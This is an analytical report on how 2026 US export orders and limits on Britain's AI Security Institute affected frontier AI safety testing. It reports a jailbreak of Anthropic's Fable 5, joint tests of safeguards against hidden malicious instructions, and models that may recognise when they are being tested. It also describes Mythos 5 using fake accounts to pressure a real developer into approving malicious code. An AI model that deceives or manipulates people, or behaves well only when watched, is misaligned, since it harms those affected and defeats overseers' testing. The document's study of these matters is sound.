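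Information that a state compels a company to disclose goes to officials first, so outside researchers will be no better informed even if a government committee obtains it. To help a university group in Toronto, a government would have to order the company to publish the material or give outsiders access. It could, for example, require every developer to report how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. It would be much harder to make a company's researchers and an outside evaluator speak frankly with each other.

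State secrecy could also be stricter than company secrecy, even if officials gave the same reason Anthropic gives now. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but a classified project could forbid both disclosures. The penalties could also be harsher, since revealing classified information may lead to prison, while an employee who breaks a company's rules may lose their job. Companies also have different policies, so an evaluator who falls out with one can still work with another, an option that a single national project would remove.

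### Research that needs no permission

Outside researchers can read what the companies publish, try to reproduce it, and study incidents that become public. Anyone with an account can also question a released model, but only under terms the company sets. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it added safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher who then repeated a June experiment on such questions could have been testing Opus 4.8 instead.

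Open-weight models don't change in this way, because researchers run their own copies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the strongest in late 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Outsiders can now investigate whether a little retraining would restore the lost skill, which they couldn't do with a closed model unless its developer let them.

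| Safety question | Can outsiders study it on a closed public model? | On an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Can users trick the model into giving dangerous help? | Yes | Yes |
| Which internal computations produce a deceptive answer? | No | Yes |
| Does retraining remove a bad behaviour or only hide it? | Rarely | Yes |
| How do the strongest unreleased models behave? | No | No |
| Would a company notice its own AI agents misbehaving? | No | No |

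The "yes" answers in the last column depend on having enough hardware. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, which is more than many university groups can afford. The findings may also not apply to closed models, whose developers use different data and training methods.

Open-weight models' lag behind the leaders matters more as progress speeds up. If the few months' lag that Schneier and Sanders estimated is six months, and the leaders are improving at twice their earlier pace, the gap equals a year of progress at the earlier pace. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, the figure METR got when it included models from all developers, the gap equals a little over eight months. Unreleased models are even further ahead. Open-weight models are therefore a good substitute for the leading models in research on how language models work in general,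 but they are a poor way to find out what the newest systems can do.

This substitute also depends on another state, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

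The exemption protects the models that foreign researchers already have, which Beijing could hardly recall anyway. Access to new releases is less certain, since officials can delay or refuse even a simplified licence. American and European alternatives include Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If Washington closed off access to American frontier models and Beijing held back its next open models, researchers elsewhere would have to work with weaker or increasingly outdated ones.

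## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government closed off two American frontier models to foreigners for 18 days. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organizations use the model for cyber defence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own employees, so it restricted access by nationality inside a frontier AI company without any change of ownership.

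### From the first letter to the last

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, but left its older models running. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

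Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

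| Who could use the models without a licence? | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents in the US | Both | Both | Both |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Foreign employees of approved organizations | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| All other foreign nationals | Neither | Neither | Both |

The table shows the access the government allowed, which was broader than what Anthropic offered because the company shut out Americans too. Oddly, it also shows that for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more.

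### The legal route

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Unlike those letters, which concerned specific buyers, Lutnick's concerned every foreign person in the world.

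The letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The models are unlikely to reach Russian military intelligence through a user such as a law firm in Ottawa, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers against every country at once.

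For foreigners inside the United States, the order relied on the deemed export rule. Under this rule, when a company releases controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person, the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The order didn't cover all non-citizen staff, because green-card holders don't count as foreign persons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explained that this was why a rumour that the order had locked the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy out of Anthropic's models was wrong.

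Letting someone use a model probably does not count as a release. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's parameters, design or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The department could answer that foreigners might copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet finished programs are exempt from the deemed export rule.

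Giving a foreign employee direct access to the parameters is probably a release, because the parameters are the technology itself, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign researchers inside the company, including those who need the parameters to study how the model works. A court that struck down the limit on customers might well leave the limit on staff in place.

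No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a start-up with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once its access was restored. S&P Global (2026) reported that Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters, unlike ordinary licence decisions, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He added that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

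### Why Anthropic shut out Americans too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and exempted green-card holders. Email addresses and payment cards don't establish a user's citizenship or green-card status.

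Much of the traffic comes from other companies' software, which has Claude built in and sends requests automatically, rather than from people logging in. If an American insurer's claims software calls Fable 5, Anthropic knows the insurer but not the Brazilian clerk using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that such indirect use could count as a deemed export, and advised companies to find out which foreign nationals could reach the models through their systems.

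Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that blocking everyone may also have served a political purpose, since it gave American customers a reason to complain. The difficulty of separating foreign customers from American ones is temporary. With a few months' notice, a company could require customers to prove their status, and a second order might then affect only foreign nationals. Companies have little trouble sorting their own staff, because American employers already have to check whether employees may work in the country.

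### The reported jailbreak

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had reported one and that officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. That company was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

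Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed no unusual capability. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5. If foreigners could get the same results from a Chinese model, barring them from Fable 5 protected very little.

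These tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had reason to play the problem down. But the government has published no evidence to counter them. Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

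Officials could still reasonably have worried about the next jailbreak. Fable 5 has all the hacking ability of Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. That would be an argument for keeping Fable 5 from everybody. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the objection that the order sorted people by nationality rather than threat, so it shut out a French engineer defending a power grid but not an American criminal.

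### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cited Reuters. Anthropic set out its side in more detail. It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique, and reported that this worked in more than 99% of cases. It also made four commitments:

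- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government testers get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- Dedicated Anthropic teams will work on joint research with the government, and the company will supply a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
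- Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The arrangement should mean more safety testing, and government researchers rarely get computing power on such terms. But the new access and information go to American officials, and none of the four commitments mentions a foreign safety institute. Anthropic said it hoped the arrangement would become a template for global coordination, but in September it withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AISI.

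### The documented effects on safety work

Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost the legal right to use Mythos 5 for 14 days and Fable 5 for 18, unless the company obtained a licence for them. At the time, Anthropic was trying to repair its safeguards, and Rozenshtein warned that a restriction on staff could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about two weeks, so the restriction evidently didn't prevent the repair, though it may have delayed it. The company hasn't said who worked on the classifier or how it divided the work between American and foreign staff.

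No affected safety researcher appears to have published a firsthand account. The closest source is internal messages that the New York Times saw and longform.social excerpted in *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee asked. Six days after the order, Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers. In the messages, employees expressed confusion and anger but didn't mention a cancelled experiment or a colleague shut out of a project.

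There also seems to be no public figure for the share of foreign nationals among the staff of American frontier companies. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote only that many foreigners work on these models at all the major companies. Carnegie's data on conference authors don't provide a figure, because they record education, not citizenship. The share affects *i*, the output of insiders. As a hypothetical example, if a third of a company's researchers were foreign persons and each lost a quarter of their output, *i* would fall from 1 to about 0.92. Safety research would fall behind capabilities research only if its teams had a larger share of foreigners or depended more on the forbidden models.

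Outside researchers lost access to Fable 5 wherever they lived. A group studying its safeguards had to stop or switch to an older model. The new classifier had a more lasting effect because it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. But Anthropic opened a programme for outside security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, so the company was still open to some outside criticism.

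Allied governments received no special treatment. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but when the British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption, it was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). European governments, companies and research institutions in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 without notice. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government to restore its international partners' access.

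Reports conflict on whether Anthropic cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web listed it among the organizations that were cut off. But on 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported only that Anthropic was going to give ENISA access. A month later, the European Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA therefore seems to have lost promised access rather than access it already had. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The order probably explains only part of that delay, since the talks had already taken weeks before June.

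### The feared effects

The most serious predictions were about losing foreign researchers. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Rozenshtein thought a lasting limit on foreign staff would make it very hard for American companies to recruit the foreigners they need. Both predictions assumed that the limit would last or spread to other companies, and it did neither. It might still influence researchers deciding whether to move to San Francisco, but no one has yet counted those who left or stayed away because of it.

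Others feared that the order would harm cooperation between governments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that keeping foreign safety institutes and allies away from such models weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* added that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and that other countries will probably rely more on open-weight models. The reasoning is sound, but 18 days was too short a time to test it.

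A less obvious danger is that the order may discourage safety research, because it grew out of such research. Amazon's researchers looked for a weakness and found one, the government heard about it, and a product with hundreds of millions of users disappeared. Companies may now be slower to invite outsiders to attack their models, and researchers may hesitate to report a flaw if the government could respond by locking out their foreign colleagues. Anthropic's new reporting programme is a sign that this hasn't happened there.

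### What 18 days can show

The June 2026 order showed that an American official can bar foreign researchers from a frontier model within hours, by private letter, without government ownership of the company or approval from Congress.

The order provides very little evidence of how much research such a limit would destroy. A researcher who produced nothing for 18 days would have lost about 5% of a year's work. Most will have lost far less, because older models remained available and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few projects could have come to depend on it.

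The order is also a poor natural experiment, because Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners. Approved American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign ones kept waiting, some of them even after the controls had ended. But these organizations wanted the model for cyber defence, so comparing them would show little about safety research.

The effect on capabilities research is just as uncertain. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that people who worry about catastrophic AI risks might welcome the order because it could slow development. Chatham House replied, in effect, that restricting models around the time of their release doesn't slow work at the frontier. The order left Anthropic free to train its next model. It might have hindered foreign engineers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in their work, but it would have hindered foreign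 safety researchers in the same way.

A nationalized project could restrict international research more than the order did. As a private company, Anthropic chose its own research, could publish its results, and answered the government in public with tests of rival models that officials might have classified in a state laboratory. NDTV reported that more than 150 experts signed an open letter supporting the company, and two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the legal and factual basis of the order. A government that employed the researchers could exclude foreigners by requiring citizenship or a security clearance, without having to stretch export law. Anthropic also spent two weeks negotiating to get its foreign customers back, which a state project that sold nothing abroad would have less reason to do.

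## Joint government testing and the 2026 limits on Britain's AI Security Institute

In September 2026 the White House again limited foreign access to American models, this time by informally asking companies to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until US officials had tested them. Because this request affected an allied government's safety testers, rather than every foreigner as the June order had, it gives more direct evidence of how joint testing fares when one government insists on going first.

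### What shared testing consists of

Shared testing consists of early access to models, common software and joint exercises. Early access lets testers examine a model before release, often with some safeguards off, so that they can measure everything the model can do, including what the safeguards would normally block. The developer can still fix a problem or delay the release. Few testers get this access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found no record of pre-release access in any of them, so the projects' evidence arrived after companies had decided to release their models.

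The best-known shared software is Inspect, AISI's open-source program for testing AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Singapore's institute has a similar tool called Moonshot, unrelated to the Chinese company of that name. Researchers could keep using existing copies of either tool whatever the US or British government decided.

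Government institutes run joint exercises through an international network founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

### Three exercises

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Mathematics, reading and language skills | US, Britain, Singapore |
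| Languages, February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with reruns by Australia and Japan |
| Agents, July 2025 | Data leaks, fraud and hacking by AI agents | Singapore, Britain, Australia, the EU, France, South Korea |

The pilot provides the clearest evidence for the value of duplicate testing. American, British and Singaporean testers gave the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school mathematics problems and measured accuracies of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9% respectively (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The three teams then shared their code and logs, and found that their programs extracted answers from the model's output differently and set different limits on how much text the model could use for reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. Working alone, its testers might have published a score about six points too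 low.

On a reading test, the American team got a score of 82.7 and the British team 73.3, though neither had made a mistake. The Americans had spent more time refining their instructions to the model. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the British team would have underestimated the danger.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the answers. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions.

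The agent exercise was the network's largest, and the United States was the only member that didn't take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages. A model could pass a task by, for example, refusing a malicious request or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The two models tested passed about 46% and 23% of the time on average. Human reviewers also checked the verdicts of two language models used as automatic judges. The judges disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient.

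Canada's institute analysed the Farsi results and found that the models often looked safer in Farsi than in English when an ordinary user's task contained a concealed attack. It concluded that this was because the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and it expects safety in Farsi to decline as the models improve. A pass rate alone would have hidden this explanation, and testers without Farsi speakers could easily have reported that the models were safer in Farsi.

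The hacking tests also had faults. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public sets of challenges, and their partners helped analyse the results. One challenge named a file that didn't exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores may have understated both models' abilities. For one of the two sets, the testers used a version whose code CAISI, the American institute, had written and published, even though the US government did not take part in the exercise.

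Exercises like these could continue even if an American national project withheld all its models, because they aimed to improve methods and used models that were already available, mostly open-weight ones. They also involved less duplication than "joint" suggests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them.

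### The network after its change of name

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. An essay in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, describes the removal of "safety" from the name as part of Washington's turn towards deregulation, but reports that unofficial US–China research exchanges continued.

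The United States stayed in the network. CAISI hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in later discussions.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's subjects, including choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and drawing out a model's full abilities. The pilot had shown that testers easily get the last two wrong. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should share as much as possible but hold back details that could help an attacker.

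Some joint testing continued between pairs of members. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), by the Singaporean and Korean institutes, followed up on the agent exercise by examining how agents handle sensitive information in 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. But Adan and colleagues found no published exercise by the wider network after July 2025. The network's public work in 2026 was mostly guidance, which helps testers only if they have models to test.

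### How AISI lost early access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Britain's Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

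On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models the companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5.

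It isn't certain that the request explains the missing test of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that only US organizations had the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. Politico inferred that the company had complied with the White House. A senior official described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that description only if American testers had already finished testing the model, or if officials enforced the policy unevenly.

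On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

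Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Forty days before the Telegraph report, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, and testing before release would have had to begin in August. The reversal only permitted companies to share models with AISI, so it doesn't establish when AISI received Mythos 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the interruption was probably shorter, given the early test of GPT-6 Astra.

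### Washington's reason and London's objection

The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. This approach has some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government that learns of them first can start repairs before anyone else knows, and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak.

British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. The Cabinet Office argued that AI risks cross national borders and that no country can tackle them alone. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a delay that protects American networks can leave British ones exposed for longer.

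The American argument supports letting US officials test first more than it supports excluding AISI, but a head start can have the same effect. If US officials use the whole 30-day review in the June executive order and the company releases the model the next day, AISI gets no time to test it before release. AISI would need either a later release or permission to start while the Americans were still testing.

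The request also put the burden almost entirely on safety work. AISI lost the chance to examine new models while companies remained free to build and launch them, so safety research slowed more than capabilities research. The effect was small, because the request affected one institute for a few weeks and AISI had other work. On 29 September, in the middle of the interruption, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) described AISI's findings of harmful behaviour by a model it had already received.

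### The December tests

On 1 December, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't get models in that state, so OpenAI was again giving AISI special access. The results don't establish that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, or that Anthropic had also resumed sharing.

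The tests took place on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building and hardening the network and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the network to hold for some time.

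Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result still shows a large jump between generations of models on a test that nobody had designed to be passed, but under these conditions it doesn't show that a member of the public could break into a real company with the released version.

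AISI could add this because it had built something new with British security experts. It also published the result, so researchers elsewhere learned of it and Britain could act on it. The National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

### How much a second government finds

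A second tester is most useful when it looks in different places from the first. In an invented example, a model has 100 serious flaws, of which American testers find 60 and British testers find 50. If the two searches are independent, the Americans should have found about 60% of the flaws the British found, or 30. The British then add about 20 new ones, and about 20 remain undiscovered.

The overlap also allows an estimate of how many flaws exist. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

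estimated total = (American finds × British finds) / finds in common

Here the estimate is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is correct. But if both teams use similar methods, they might find 45 of the same flaws. The British team then adds only 5 new ones, and the estimate falls to about 67. The two governments would have found 65 flaws between them and would think they had missed about two, when they had missed 35. They also can't calculate the estimate without comparing lists, which secrecy could prevent.

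Common software therefore makes results easier to compare, but it also exposes institutes that run the same tests to the same faults. The challenge with the misnamed file would have misled every government that used it until someone read the records. AISI's own network avoided this problem because it was new and the testers had no borrowed tasks to rely on.

No public comparison seems to exist of what CAISI and AISI each found in the same frontier model, so the overlap between their findings is unknown. The June episode suggests that two governments can miss the same flaw, since both had reportedly tested Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak. Even if that flaw was minor, the episode is a reason to want more kinds of testers, including companies and universities, and not only more governments.

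A second tester can also dispute a developer's explanation of test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than any other model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behave better. Either training has improved the models or they have become better at recognizing tests. If they recognize tests, good results are weak evidence of how they will behave in use. In a few cases during the agent exercise, models had already remarked that their surroundings were simulated. A developer has an interest in the explanation that training worked, and an outside government can challenge that explanation only if it has had access to the models.

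More testing also creates more chances for an accident. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that AISI gave agents internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the agents' full abilities. In one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. An American official could fairly cite this incident as a reason not to send unreleased models abroad, although American companies had similar accidents in 2026.

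The evidence favours having a second government run tests too, mainly because its tests catch measurement errors and add languages and test designs that the first government lacks. They add much less if the second institute only repeats the first one's benchmarks.

### Voluntary access and state ownership

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, but companies have had good reasons to do so, since they get expert testing and some public credibility. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But American developers depend far more on the US government than on the British government, especially after the June order, so even a request from the White House can outweigh years of cooperation with AISI.

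A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give AISI some leverage over products meant for the British public, but it would have given AISI none over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organizations.

State ownership would make AISI's access to American models more fragile by leaving it with a single supplier. In early September, AISI could still work on OpenAI's newest model while it lacked access to Anthropic's.

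State ownership could also make access more secure if the two governments signed a lasting agreement. A private company can't promise AISI early access when Washington may overrule it, but a government that owned the models could. It might even clear British staff to examine the trained parameters, which companies guard closely. Access would then depend on relations between the two governments, which Butcher describes as still divided over AI regulation after the October reversal.

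If such an agreement had kept AISI's findings secret, researchers outside the two governments would never have heard about the December tests.

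## Research security and the movement of scientists since 2018

The limits on foreign access in 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short to affect many papers. Earlier American measures against Chinese influence on research lasted years. Economists and sociologists have compared the scientists affected by those measures with similar scientists who weren't. The government didn't classify the research, so these comparisons estimate the damage from investigations and suspicion alone.

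### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). Many cases involved researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese affiliations or income while receiving federal grants. About 150 academic scientists were under open investigation, and prosecutors charged two dozen of them, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022). One of those charged was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department formally ended the initiative in February 2022 but broadened its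 strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, ran a parallel campaign. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). Some scientists lost their funding or jobs. *Pandora's Box* reports that a later director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers.

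A chilling effect occurs when fear of attracting suspicion makes people avoid things they are legally free to do. The 214 scientists equal about 0.6% of the 35,140 whom Jia and colleagues identified as having collaborators in China. If the whole group's research suffered, the investigations themselves can explain only a small part of the harm.

### American scientists with Chinese coauthors

Jia and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed:

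effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

The affected group was life scientists in the United States who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group had coauthors in other foreign countries but none in China. Average yearly citations fell from 383.8 in 2015–2018 to 147.4 in 2019–2021 in the affected group, and from 114.0 to 47.9 in the comparison group. Both fell steeply because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. But the affected group's later average was 38.4% of its earlier one, compared with 42.0% for the comparison group, so it was about 9% lower than it would have been if both groups' citations had fallen by the same proportion.

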